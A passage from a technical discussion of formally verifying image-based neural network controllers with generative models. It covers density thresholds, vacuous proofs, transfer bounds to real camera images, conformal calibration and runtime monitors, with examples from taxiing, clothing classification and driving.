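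Like other continuous generators, VeriFlow also produces images that fall between groups. Raising the density threshold cannot remove these images while keeping the groups on either side, because the threshold only sets the radius of an L1 ball, which is connected at any radius. Training a separate flow for each digit avoids some of these images.

### Unfamiliar images with higher density

A further difficulty is that a flow often gives unfamiliar images a high density, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and then calculated the density of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image,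 this difference means that the density of a typical house-number image is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

A flow trained on clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, did the same, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

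To test whether house numbers received higher densities because Glow's determinant can vary from image to image, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version with a constant determinant, built from additive coupling layers like VeriFlow's. House numbers still received higher densities than CIFAR-10 images. An approximate calculation suggests that this is because house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, which puts them closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. The researchers could raise the density of either dataset by making its images greyer.

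They add that a Laplace prior would not change this. Their formula doesn't quite settle that case, because it relies on a second derivative that is zero almost everywhere for the Laplace distribution. The conclusion is still plausible, since a density that peaks in the middle tends to be higher for data packed closely around the peak. Abu Zaid and colleagues report no test of VeriFlow on unfamiliar images.

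A density threshold removes noise effectively, which is why VeriFlow's counterexamples look better than those of an unrestricted search. For verification, the main problem is that it can keep images that are too plain. A flow trained on taxi images could easily place a blank grey rectangle among its densest 1%, and the proof would then have to cover it. The threshold could also exclude a detailed view of a wet runway, even though the controller might fail on it.

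### Density depends on the units

Better training would not solve the whole problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the exact true density doesn't identify unusual inputs. This is because an invertible change of representation loses no information about the scene but, by the change-of-variables formula, multiplies the density by a factor that differs from image to image.

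If a camera stores the square root of each pixel's brightness instead of the brightness itself, as many image formats roughly do, the density at a pixel of brightness x is multiplied by 2√x. This factor is 0.4 for a dark pixel of 0.04 and 1.6 for a bright one of 0.64. For taxi images of 128 pixels, the density of a uniformly bright image relative to a uniformly dark one therefore rises by a factor of 4¹²⁸, or about 10⁷⁷. The same scenes occur just as often, but a different set of images now makes up the densest 90%.

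Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For nearly any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible change of representation under which the density follows that ranking. With two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test also depends on density values, so it has the same weakness. Le Lan and Dinh grant that nobody chooses pixel formats to mislead a verifier, but they point out that cameras and processing software also transform images in ways that nobody chose with density in mind.

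An invertible change of representation does not alter the probability of a set of images, so a set that holds 90% of the flow's output still holds 90% afterwards. A VeriFlow proof for the 90% ball would therefore show, in any representation, that the network is safe on at least 90% of what the flow generates. The claim that these are the most realistic 90% does depend on the representation. Ratios of two densities don't change with the representation either, and neither does an ideal discriminator's score, which is based on such a ratio, but someone has to specify the second distribution.

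### Blank, blurred and cartoon-like images

Researchers still disagree about why trained models give simple images such high densities. *Resultant* (2024) calls the problem unresolved and lists several explanations, including the invertible architecture of flows and their reliance on correlations between neighbouring pixels. It also notes that simplicity cannot fully explain the effect, which sometimes occurs without a difference in complexity between the two sets of images.

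*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simple images lie on thin, low-dimensional sets where the density peaks sharply. A peak can be high and still contain almost no probability. If a model assigns probability 0.001 to an interval one millionth wide, the density there is 1,000, so an upper level set includes the interval before almost anything else, although only one draw in a thousand lands in it. The paper's method therefore accepts an image only if its density is high and the model's images also vary in many independent directions around it. In VeriFlow, the density depends only on the latent norm, so simple images with a high density must lie near the centre of the latent space, where draws rarely land.

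Diffusion models have the same tendency. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers generation towards images with high probability density. On CIFAR-10, its images had higher density than all 512 ordinary samples at every noise level they compared. With models for larger images, whose training data contained no cartoons, the sampler produced blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings or blurred photographs, depending on the noise level at which steering began.

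Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring photographs of faces always raised the density, and that more blur raised it further. The density had a 97% correlation with how small the image file became after compression. That figure probably overstates the relation for ordinary photographs, because six sevenths of the 1,344 images were artificially blurred. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that good image generation has to avoid the highest densities as well as the lowest.

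Two later papers support this. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) uses density to control the amount of detail in a generated image, and cites an earlier observation that rescaling the latent values also changes the detail. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that only extract features from images, and finds the same bias toward simple images. A flow trained on runway images very likely has this bias too.

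### Bounding the probability of failure

The other option is to give up the demand that no image fail. The engineer instead tries to prove that, for latent values drawn from the prior, the probability of a failure is at most some small number ε:

P(f(G(s, z)) is unacceptable) ≤ ε.

A single artifact then no longer blocks the proof. Nobody has to decide which images count as realistic either, because rare ones contribute little.

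Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, calculate guaranteed bounds of this kind for latent points drawn evenly from a line segment. The segment joins the latent points of two photographs, for instance a face and its mirror image, so the images in between show the head turning. Their system, ApproxLine, passes the segment through the generator and the classifier. Each layer bends it into more pieces, and every piece carries a weight equal to its share of the original segment. To save memory, the system encloses neighbouring short pieces in a box that carries their combined weight. The total weight of the pieces and boxes that are certainly acceptable is a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable output. Adding the weight of those that might be acceptable gives the upper bound.

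The tests used portraits of 64 × 64 pixels, a decoder of 74,128 neurons and a network that detects 40 attributes such as baldness. For 100 pairs of portraits, the upper and lower bounds differed on average by less than 0.002, after less than 30 seconds of computation. Exact calculation often ran out of memory, and methods based on convex shapes proved nothing, since a convex shape around the segment's images also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces. In one example, the segment ran from a portrait's latent point in the direction that adds a moustache. The system proved that 30 of the 40 attributes never changed along it, and that the detector's answer on beards was right for between 83.522% and 83.528% of it.

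These percentages describe a segment, which has probability zero under the prior, and the points on it are not typical draws. With 32 Gaussian latent variables, the midpoint between two typical independent draws lies about 4.0 from the origin, closer than 99% of draws. A result for the segment therefore does not give a failure rate for the generator's normal output.

Covering the whole prior requires dividing the latent space into cells. The verifier tries to prove each cell safe, and the engineer adds up the prior probability of every cell without a proof. If a uniform prior over two variables is divided into 100 equal cells and 97 have proofs, the probability of failure is at most 3%. The prior probability outside the latent box also counts as possible failure. For eight independent standard Gaussian variables, each limited to ±3, this adds 2.1% to the bound. The number of cells grows quickly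 with the number of latent variables, which limits the method to small generators or loose bounds.

Random sampling is a strong alternative to proof. If 3,000 random draws produce no failure, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the generator's size. A proof offers certainty about the generator's distribution, and it can be faster when the bounds must be very tight. A confidence interval of width 0.002 at 99.99% confidence can take nearly four million draws, and the sampling runs of Mirman and colleagues often exceeded their 60-second limit. For most engineers, though, the uncertainty from 3,000 draws will be much smaller than the uncertainty about the generator.

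### When the generator's probabilities are wrong

A failure probability of 0.1% depends on the prior and the generator. Mirman and colleagues note that such a result tests the classifier only if one trusts the generator. Otherwise, it measures how consistent the two networks are with each other.

The failure probability measured over a generator's output can overstate how often the network fails on sound images. In the earlier invented example, where artifacts caused about 98% of the failures, the probability is 0.51% over the generator's output but 0.01% on sound images. An engineer who needed a rate below 0.1% would reject the network even though it meets that requirement on sound images.

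The proven failure probability can also be far too low. Suppose low sun appears in one generated image in 1,000 but in one real image in 20, and the network always fails in low sun. The proof correctly gives a failure rate of 0.1% for generated images, but the rate for real camera images would be 5%. Generators do get such proportions wrong, as the diffusion models of Salmona and colleagues did with handwritten digits. These errors matter less to a proof that no image fails, because it covers the low-sun images however rarely the generator produces them.

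If δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the camera give to any set of images, then

real failure probability ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the bound is 5.1%, so a tighter proof would hardly improve it. δ is also hard to measure in the space of all images. A generator with few latent variables almost never matches a real image exactly, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless unless real images close to generated ones count as covered.

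A failure probability per image also doesn't determine how often failures occur over a whole taxi run. At one image per second, a three-minute run involves 180 images. If each image independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, about 16% of runs include at least one. If failures instead depend on the weather, which hardly changes in three minutes, perhaps only one run in 1,000 is affected, but the controller may fail on every image in that run.

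## Proofs that hold for images no camera produces

A proof that the network handles every generated image correctly suffers little if the generator produces some kinds of images too often or too rarely. But if the generator leaves out images that a real camera would produce, the proof can be vacuous. The verifier then reports success, but the result shows little about how the network behaves on a runway.

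### Properties that nothing puts to the test

Engineers met this problem long before neural networks, in model checking, the automatic proof of properties of circuits and programs. One such property is "whenever a device sends a request, it receives a grant within ten clock cycles". If a wiring mistake blocks every request, the design still satisfies this property, but only vacuously, because the property's condition never occurs.

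Beer, Ben-David and colleagues turned this into a test in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). A property holds vacuously if one could replace some part of it with anything and it would still hold. In the blocked design, "receives a grant" could become "never receives a grant" and the proof would still succeed. They reported that about a fifth of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Kupferman and Vardi extended the test to a richer logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. Both papers describe how a tool can produce an "interesting witness", a run of the system in which the condition does occur and the property holds.

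A latent-space proof has a hidden condition of the same kind. Applied to camera images, it establishes only this:

for every state s in S and every real image x taken from s: if x = G(s, z) for some z in Z, then f(x) is acceptable.

If the generator reproduces no real image, the condition is never met and the statement is vacuously true. An interesting witness, meaning a case where the condition is met, would be a photograph that the generator reproduces for the right state.

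Vacuity in this broader sense comes in degrees. In the worst case, no generated image is close to a real one. More often, the generated set covers the easy images, such as a dry runway at noon with bright markings, on which the network would have done well anyway. Truncating the latent box can narrow a proof toward such images, since it removes unusual images along with bad ones.

The generator can also produce realistic images of the wrong state. Suppose a faulty position sensor recorded every training position 0.6 m too close to the centreline, and both networks learned from those recordings. Given a position of 3 m, the generator draws the runway as seen from 3.6 m, and the perception network estimates 3 m from that image. The verifier finds no error, even though the perception network is wrong by 0.6 m every time on the real runway. The two networks' errors cancel in the proof because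 they come from the same labels. Inspecting the images wouldn't reveal the problem, since they are all realistic.

### Four inputs and 128 pixels

Real images almost never match generated ones exactly, because a generator with four inputs can produce at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of 128-pixel images. The taxi generator in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and is piecewise linear, so this surface consists of finitely many flat pieces. These pieces take up no volume in the space of all images, just as a sheet with no thickness takes up no volume in a room. When the state is fixed, only the two latent variables can vary, and the pieces are two-dimensional.

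Real images don't lie exactly on these sheets, because sensor noise changes each pixel separately. If a generator drew every noise-free scene exactly and the camera's noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, moving along the sheet could absorb the noise in two directions but not in the other 126. A typical photograph would then lie about 0.01 × √126 ≈ 0.11 from the nearest generated image of the same state. Adding a few more latent variables would hardly reduce this distance.

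Almost every proof of this kind is vacuous in the strict model-checking sense. Such a proof is useful for a real camera only if it can be extended from generated images to the real images near them.

### The margin that a proof needs

Let x be a real image from a state with position p. Suppose that some generated image x′ of the same state, with latent values inside the box, lies within a pixel distance r of x. Suppose also that the network's position estimate f changes by at most L metres per unit of pixel distance. If the verifier has proved an error of at most e for all generated images, then

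|f(x) − p| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − p| ≤ L·r + e.

To conclude that the error on real images is at most t, the verifier must therefore prove e ≤ t − L·r. The verifier supplies e, and a separate analysis of the network can bound L. The distance r depends on the camera and the world, so analyzing the two networks cannot determine it.

In an invented example, the tolerance is 0.5 m and the verifier has proved an error of at most 0.3 m on generated images, leaving a margin of 0.2 m. With L = 2 and r = 0.4, the estimate on a real image may differ by up to 0.8 m from the estimate on its generated neighbour, so the bound on the real error is 1.1 m. The 0.2 m margin is enough only for distances up to 0.1, less than the 0.11 that sensor noise alone produced above. The network may still meet the tolerance on real images, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

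Retraining the network until L = 0.4 would solve the problem by lowering the bound to 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46 m. But L can't be arbitrarily small, because a useful network has to respond to changes in position. If its error is at most 0.3 m on generated images from 3 m and 5 m, its two estimates must differ by at least 1.4 m. If the images are a distance of 2 apart, L is at least 0.7. L can be 0.4 only if they are at least 3.5 apart. The distance between generated and real images therefore has to be much smaller than the distance between images from clearly different positions.

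Now suppose the retraining worked, and every recorded image lies within 0.4 of a generated one. All the recordings show a clean runway. Then fresh tyre marks darken 12 pixels of the image by 0.3 each. The nearest generated image still shows clean tarmac, at a distance of 0.3 × √12 ≈ 1.04. The aircraft is at 3 m. The network would estimate 3.3 m from the clean image, but it mistakes the edge of the marks for part of the centreline and estimates 3.7 m. Its error of 0.7 m exceeds the tolerance. The proof about generated images is still correct, and so is the value of L, which allows the estimate to change by up to 0.42 m over this distance. The assumption that r is at most 0.4 is false, although the recordings gave no reason to doubt it.

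Pixel distance also ignores what a change looks like. Random noise of about 0.09 in every pixel changes the image by the same distance as those tyre marks, although it is much less likely to resemble a painted line. Because L has to hold in the worst direction, the bound is the same for harmless noise as for the most misleading change of that size.

A verifier could avoid some of this slack by checking every image near a generated one directly:

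for all s in S, all z in Z and all δ of length at most r: f(G(s, z) + δ) is acceptable.

Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work, which would raise the number of inputs from four to 132. A tool that accepts only intervals would also have to enclose the ball of radius 0.4 in a cube. The cube's corners lie 4.5 from its centre, so the proof would have to cover much larger changes than intended.

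In a control loop, the analysis has to widen the range of steering angles to account for the margin. Under the taxi study's steering law, a 0.8 m shift in the position estimate changes the angle by 0.74 × 0.8 ≈ 0.59 degrees, even if the heading estimate stays the same. At 5 m/s, with 5 m between the wheels, holding this extra angle for a second turns the aircraft about 0.59 degrees further. A grid cell is 0.47 degrees tall, so each cell's set of possible successors grows by one or two cells at each end. The analysis then has to follow all of these successors each second, and the proof may no longer hold for cells near the runway's edge.

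### The generator that skipped the dashes

The taxi study contains an example of an incomplete generator. Besides the small network that imitates their convolutional GAN, Katz and colleagues trained a second small network adversarially, using the discriminator from the larger GAN.

The second generator suffered from mode collapse, meaning it produced only a few of the kinds of image in the training data. It appeared to generate only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centreline. A discriminator that evaluates one image at a time has no direct way to penalise this, because a gap between dashes is a realistic view of a runway and the problem is only that image after image shows one.

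A proof over this generator would not have covered any image with a dash. The researchers used the imitating network for verification, so it is unknown whether the collapsed one would have made the proofs easier. It might have made them harder, since a controller given images without dashes has to rely on the line at the runway's edge. Either way, the result would not have applied to a large part of the taxi run.

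Their recall measure exposed the collapse. For each training image oᵢ with its known state sᵢ, a tool searches the latent space for the closest generated image of the same state:

dᵢ = the smallest value of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖ over all permitted z.

The recall at a distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. The search uses neural network verification, so it can approximate the true minimum to a chosen accuracy, whereas ordinary gradient descent might stop at a worse image. Turning a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, though the differences are usually spread over the whole picture. The collapsed generator had clearly larger distances than the other one, and its worst match was missing large sections of a dash.

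The better generator's worst match may be more worrying. It came from near the limits of the state range, and the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle than in the real image, as it would be after a small change in heading. This flaw is much smaller than the other generator's in pixel distance, but a network that estimates the heading from the edge line could be very sensitive to it.

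The recall curve is the closest thing in the study to an estimate of r, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it uses the training images. Nobody needs a proof for those, since one can run the controller on all 10,000 and check the results. Their distances matter only as evidence about unrecorded images, and the generator probably matches its training images more closely than it matches those. Fresh recordings would be better evidence. If 3,000 of them, chosen at random, all lie within r, one can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of images from the same conditions lie farther away.

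The second weakness is that "the same conditions" are very narrow. All the training images come from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, starting about 300 metres down it. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A recall of 100% on these images would not measure recall at dusk or on the rest of the runway.

Katz and colleagues also compared the controller's behaviour on simulator images and generated ones. The estimates scattered similarly around the true values for both. Nine simulated taxi runs from different starting positions followed similar paths with either kind of image, and all stayed on the runway and converged towards the centre. These results are arguably better evidence than pixel distances because the runs concern steering, which is the subject of the proof, but they cover only nine starting positions in the same simulator.

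### Twenty-five proofs about clothing

Toledo and colleagues report no recall figure for their 25 proofs about the clothing classifier. They mention recall only as a possible guide for building better generators in the future.

All 25 proofs came from the verifier nnenum. Each requirement was run five times, and a requirement that is true of a fixed classifier and decoder is true in every run, so the 25 proofs may cover as few as five different requirements.

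The decoder has two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons. Each neuron switches on or off across a straight line in the latent plane, and 24 lines divide a plane into at most 301 regions. Before a final step limits each pixel's brightness, every image is a fixed background plus a mixture of 24 fixed patterns. All the images the decoder can generate lie on one folded two-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional pixel space, which has to represent ten kinds of clothing.

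Some of the proofs could also be vacuous in the model-checking sense. Ten of the requirements have the form "if the network ranks class a first, then its score for class a is closer to that for b than to that for c". One of these applies only to images that the network classifies as sneakers, so it holds automatically if the small decoder never generates such an image. The other ten requirements drop the condition, so they can't be vacuous in this way. The published total doesn't separate the two types.

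An easy way to check that the proof isn't vacuous is to draw random latent values until the network calls a generated picture a sneaker. That picture is the kind of "interesting witness" used in model checking. Testing the rule on real photographs is even more informative, and anyone can do it because the rule needs no true labels. One real sneaker for which the network breaks the rule would show that the proof doesn't carry over to real clothing. If thousands of real pictures all satisfied the rule, that would be better evidence about clothing than the proof, which would add only a guarantee about generated pictures.

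The 25 proofs show that nnenum can complete its analysis of a combined decoder and classifier, and that some requirements hold throughout a small family of garment-like pictures. This was a useful result in 2021, but it is very weak evidence that the classifier meets the requirements on real clothes.

### Conditions on a learned set of changes

One way to address vacuous guarantees is to state what a good generator must achieve and then train for it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs of images, such as the same scene in two kinds of light. Their generator takes an original image and some latent values and produces an altered version. The image's perturbation set contains every version the generator can produce from a bounded ball of latent values. Because the generator receives the original image, it has less freedom to change the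 scene itself than one that receives only a position and a heading.

They define two conditions for a real pair. The necessary subset condition requires the perturbation set to contain an image within a small distance of the real altered image. This distance is the r in the transfer bound. The sufficient likelihood condition requires the generator to give the real altered image a high enough probability density, averaged over random latent values.

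Their main theorem derives the necessary subset condition from the training of a conditional VAE. During training, the encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a distribution over latent values. Suppose the squared distance between the decoded image and the real one averages at most E over this distribution. Then any region with probability 1 − α contains at least one latent point whose decoded image is within squared distance E/(1 − α) of the real one, since otherwise the average would exceed E. A second quantity from the training objective limits how far the encoder's distribution can be from the prior, and this places the point inside a ball of known radius.

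The argument is sound, but it applies only to pairs for which someone has computed these quantities. For a pair that nobody has recorded, we can only assume they are small. Wong and Kolter also note that the theorem's ideal limit, in which the distance shrinks to zero, may be unattainable in practice. The necessary subset condition does not exclude extra images, since the set of all pixel patterns satisfies it.

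The measured distances are not small enough for the transfer bound either. For common disturbances of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as fog and blur, the approximation error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error over pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical difference is √0.005 ≈ 0.07 per value. For comparison, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests classifiers of the same photographs against attacks that change each value by at most 8/255, or 0.03. An attacker with that allowance can usually fool an ordinary classifier. The remaining gap between generated and real images is not the work of an attacker, so the classifier may well be right on both. But no bound based on distance alone could prove it without special training of the classifier. (The true gap may also be smaller than the reported one, since a search for the best latent values can miss them.)

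Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, built on this work and verified classifiers over learned perturbation sets. They tried to prove that a classifier keeps its correct answer for every version of an image within a given latent radius. Robey, whose thesis reprints the study, reports how many of 100 correctly classified images got a proof within 20 minutes:

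| Change to the image | Latent radius 0.1 | Latent radius 0.2 | Latent radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The radius counts standard deviations of the prior, so all three columns concern a region near its centre. Even with only two latent variables, a disc of radius 0.5 would hold about 12% of the prior's draws, and one of radius 0.1 about 0.5%. With more variables, the shares are smaller still. Wong and Kolter's theorem guarantees a close match only within a much larger ball, which needs a radius of about 1.2 to hold half of the draws from two variables. The generator may therefore produce a good likeness of a strongly slanted digit from a latent point that no proof has covered. The proofs for brightness and blur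 still mostly succeeded at radius 0.5 and might have gone further, while those for shear had stopped succeeding at much smaller radii.

Another result in the thesis shows that more inputs can be verified without any evidence that the classifier handles real altered images better. Compared with ordinary training, training with learned perturbations raised the share of digits with a proof against shear at radius 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. Accuracy on generated images rose from 71.6% to 96.5%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 97.9% to 97.2%. The classifier may have learned to read slanted digits, or, if the same generator supplied the training images and the property, it may have learned patterns specific to that generator. Testing both classifiers on digits slanted with the exact formula for shear would settle the question for this example, but nobody has such a formula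 for snow or dusk.

### Calibrating the proof on real runs

One can measure how far the real control loop departs from the surrogate system, rather than the distance between images. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound the next one, suits this purpose.

In the taxi example, the verifier has computed an interval of possible steering angles for each grid cell. Engineers then record, say, 99 real taxi runs. For each run, they note the largest amount by which the real steering angle fell outside the interval for the aircraft's cell, or zero if it never did. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the runs. So there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded values.

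If that value is 0.6 degrees, the engineers widen every interval by 0.6 degrees at both ends and recompute which cells can lead to which. A run that stays within the limit follows a path on the new map, so it stays on the runway if it starts in a cell proved safe on that map. This doesn't require L or r. Images that the generator can't draw, or draws for the wrong state, matter only as far as they affect the steering. The position records do have to be right, because with the faulty sensor described earlier, the real angles would fall within the intervals of the wrong cells.

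The guarantee covers 95% of runs. To cover 99.9%, the method needs at least 999 recorded runs, or about 50 hours of taxiing at three minutes per run. The guarantee also averages over conditions, so if 3% of runs take place in low sun, the controller could exceed the limit on all of them and the 95% figure would still be correct. If the airport resurfaces the runway, the recorded runs no longer represent future ones.

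A more basic objection is that the engineers don't need a generator or a verifier to get a guarantee of the same strength about the quantity they care about. They could sort the same 99 runs by largest distance from the centreline and take the 95th smallest value as a limit. As long as conditions stay the same, this is simpler and will often give a tighter limit. The surrogate proof is worth the extra work only if it supports conclusions about runs unlike the recorded ones, such as those from starting positions that are too dangerous to try. Those conclusions assume that the gap in steering angles stays as small as it was in the recordings, which conformal prediction can't justify.

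### Checking the assumption on the road

A vehicle can also check whether the proof applies to each image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), for a network developed by Audi that reads a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to. Their proof uses no generator and begins at a layer of neurons close to the output, where the network has already reduced the image to a short list of values.

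They ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer. These limits alone were often too loose for a proof, so in some cases they also recorded limits for the difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. The verifier then covered every combination of values within the limits. On the road, a monitor checks the values from each new image against the same limits and warns if one falls outside.

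Latent-space verification relies on the belief that real images lie close to generated ones. Here, the monitor checks each image against the proof's limits and issues a warning if the image violates them. The proof needs no transfer bound because it starts from exactly the values that the monitor checks.

A guarantee can still be vacuous because of the property's condition. Cheng and colleagues expressed the condition "if the road bends to the right" by training a second small network to recognise right-hand bends from the same neurons. They could then prove that the car's network never suggests steering far to the left when the second network classifies the road as bending right, but not that it never suggests driving straight on.

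The proof does not cover any right-hand bend that the second network fails to recognise. If such images make up a share γ of all images, the researchers state the guarantee with a probability of 1 − γ. This can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If right-hand bends make up 10% of images and the second network misses a fifth of them, γ is 2% and the stated probability is 98%, even though the proof does not cover one in five right-hand bends.

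The two networks may also fail together, because both depend on the same neuron values. If glare keeps the earlier layers from detecting a bend, the car's network may suggest driving into the wrong lane while the second network reports no bend. The neuron values can all be typical of a straight road, so the monitor gives no warning. Cheng and colleagues also found that the second network did hardly better than chance at detecting conditions such as traffic in the next lane, probably because the car's network discards information it doesn't need for its output.

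The other drawback is false warnings. With 10,000 independent training images, a new image from the same conditions has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of falling outside the recorded range of a given neuron. For 100 neurons, this adds up to at most 2% of images, or an average of one warning every 50 seconds at one image per second. The real rate is probably lower because neurons often vary together. The vehicle still needs a safe response to a warning, and if warnings are frequent, that response should not be an emergency stop.

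A similar monitor for a latent-space proof would check whether the neuron values from the camera image fall within the limits of those that the generator's images produce. But these limits depend on the state, which the network itself has to estimate on board. Limits wide enough for all states would accept pictures from 3 m and 4 m alike. The monitor would therefore need an independent measurement of the position, such as from satellite navigation, at least during trials.

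### People who review the specification

Robey accepts that the favourable conditions of Wong and Kolter may not hold in practice. He expects people will have to check both the changes a generator has learned and the counterexamples a verifier returns. He compares this to industry, where verification and product teams keep revising the specification together. The generator is part of the specification in this method, so it makes sense to treat it the same way.

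Wu and colleagues point out that people can examine a counterexample to tell whether the classifier or the generator has failed, and to learn where the generator needs more training data. They add that when a proof succeeds, the generator "represents a large class of inputs" for which the classifier is known to be robust. But a successful proof provides no image to examine, and it doesn't show whether that class includes many of the images a camera could produce.

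Reviewers therefore have to generate their own pictures. Wu and colleagues illustrate their generators with images taken at regular steps through the latent space. Ten steps for each of two latent variables give 100 pictures for one image or state. The taxi study's 16,384 cells would need about 1.6 million pictures, and with eight latent variables a single state would need 100 million, so in practice reviewers will look at a small sample.

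Sampling a generator's output is a reasonably good way to find bad images but a poor way to notice missing ones. A reviewer looking through the output of the collapsed taxi generator might approve many views of tarmac before realising that none contains a dash. A more effective review would start with a list of the conditions the aircraft will meet: a dash in view, no dash in view, low sun, standing water, fresh tyre marks. For each condition, the reviewer takes a real recording, finds the closest generated image of the same state and compares the two side by side. For tyre marks, a marked runway would appear next to a clean one, and the reviewer could see what was missing without a distance measure. The list has to come from people who know the airport, because a condition that nobody recorded is absent from both the generator and the proof.
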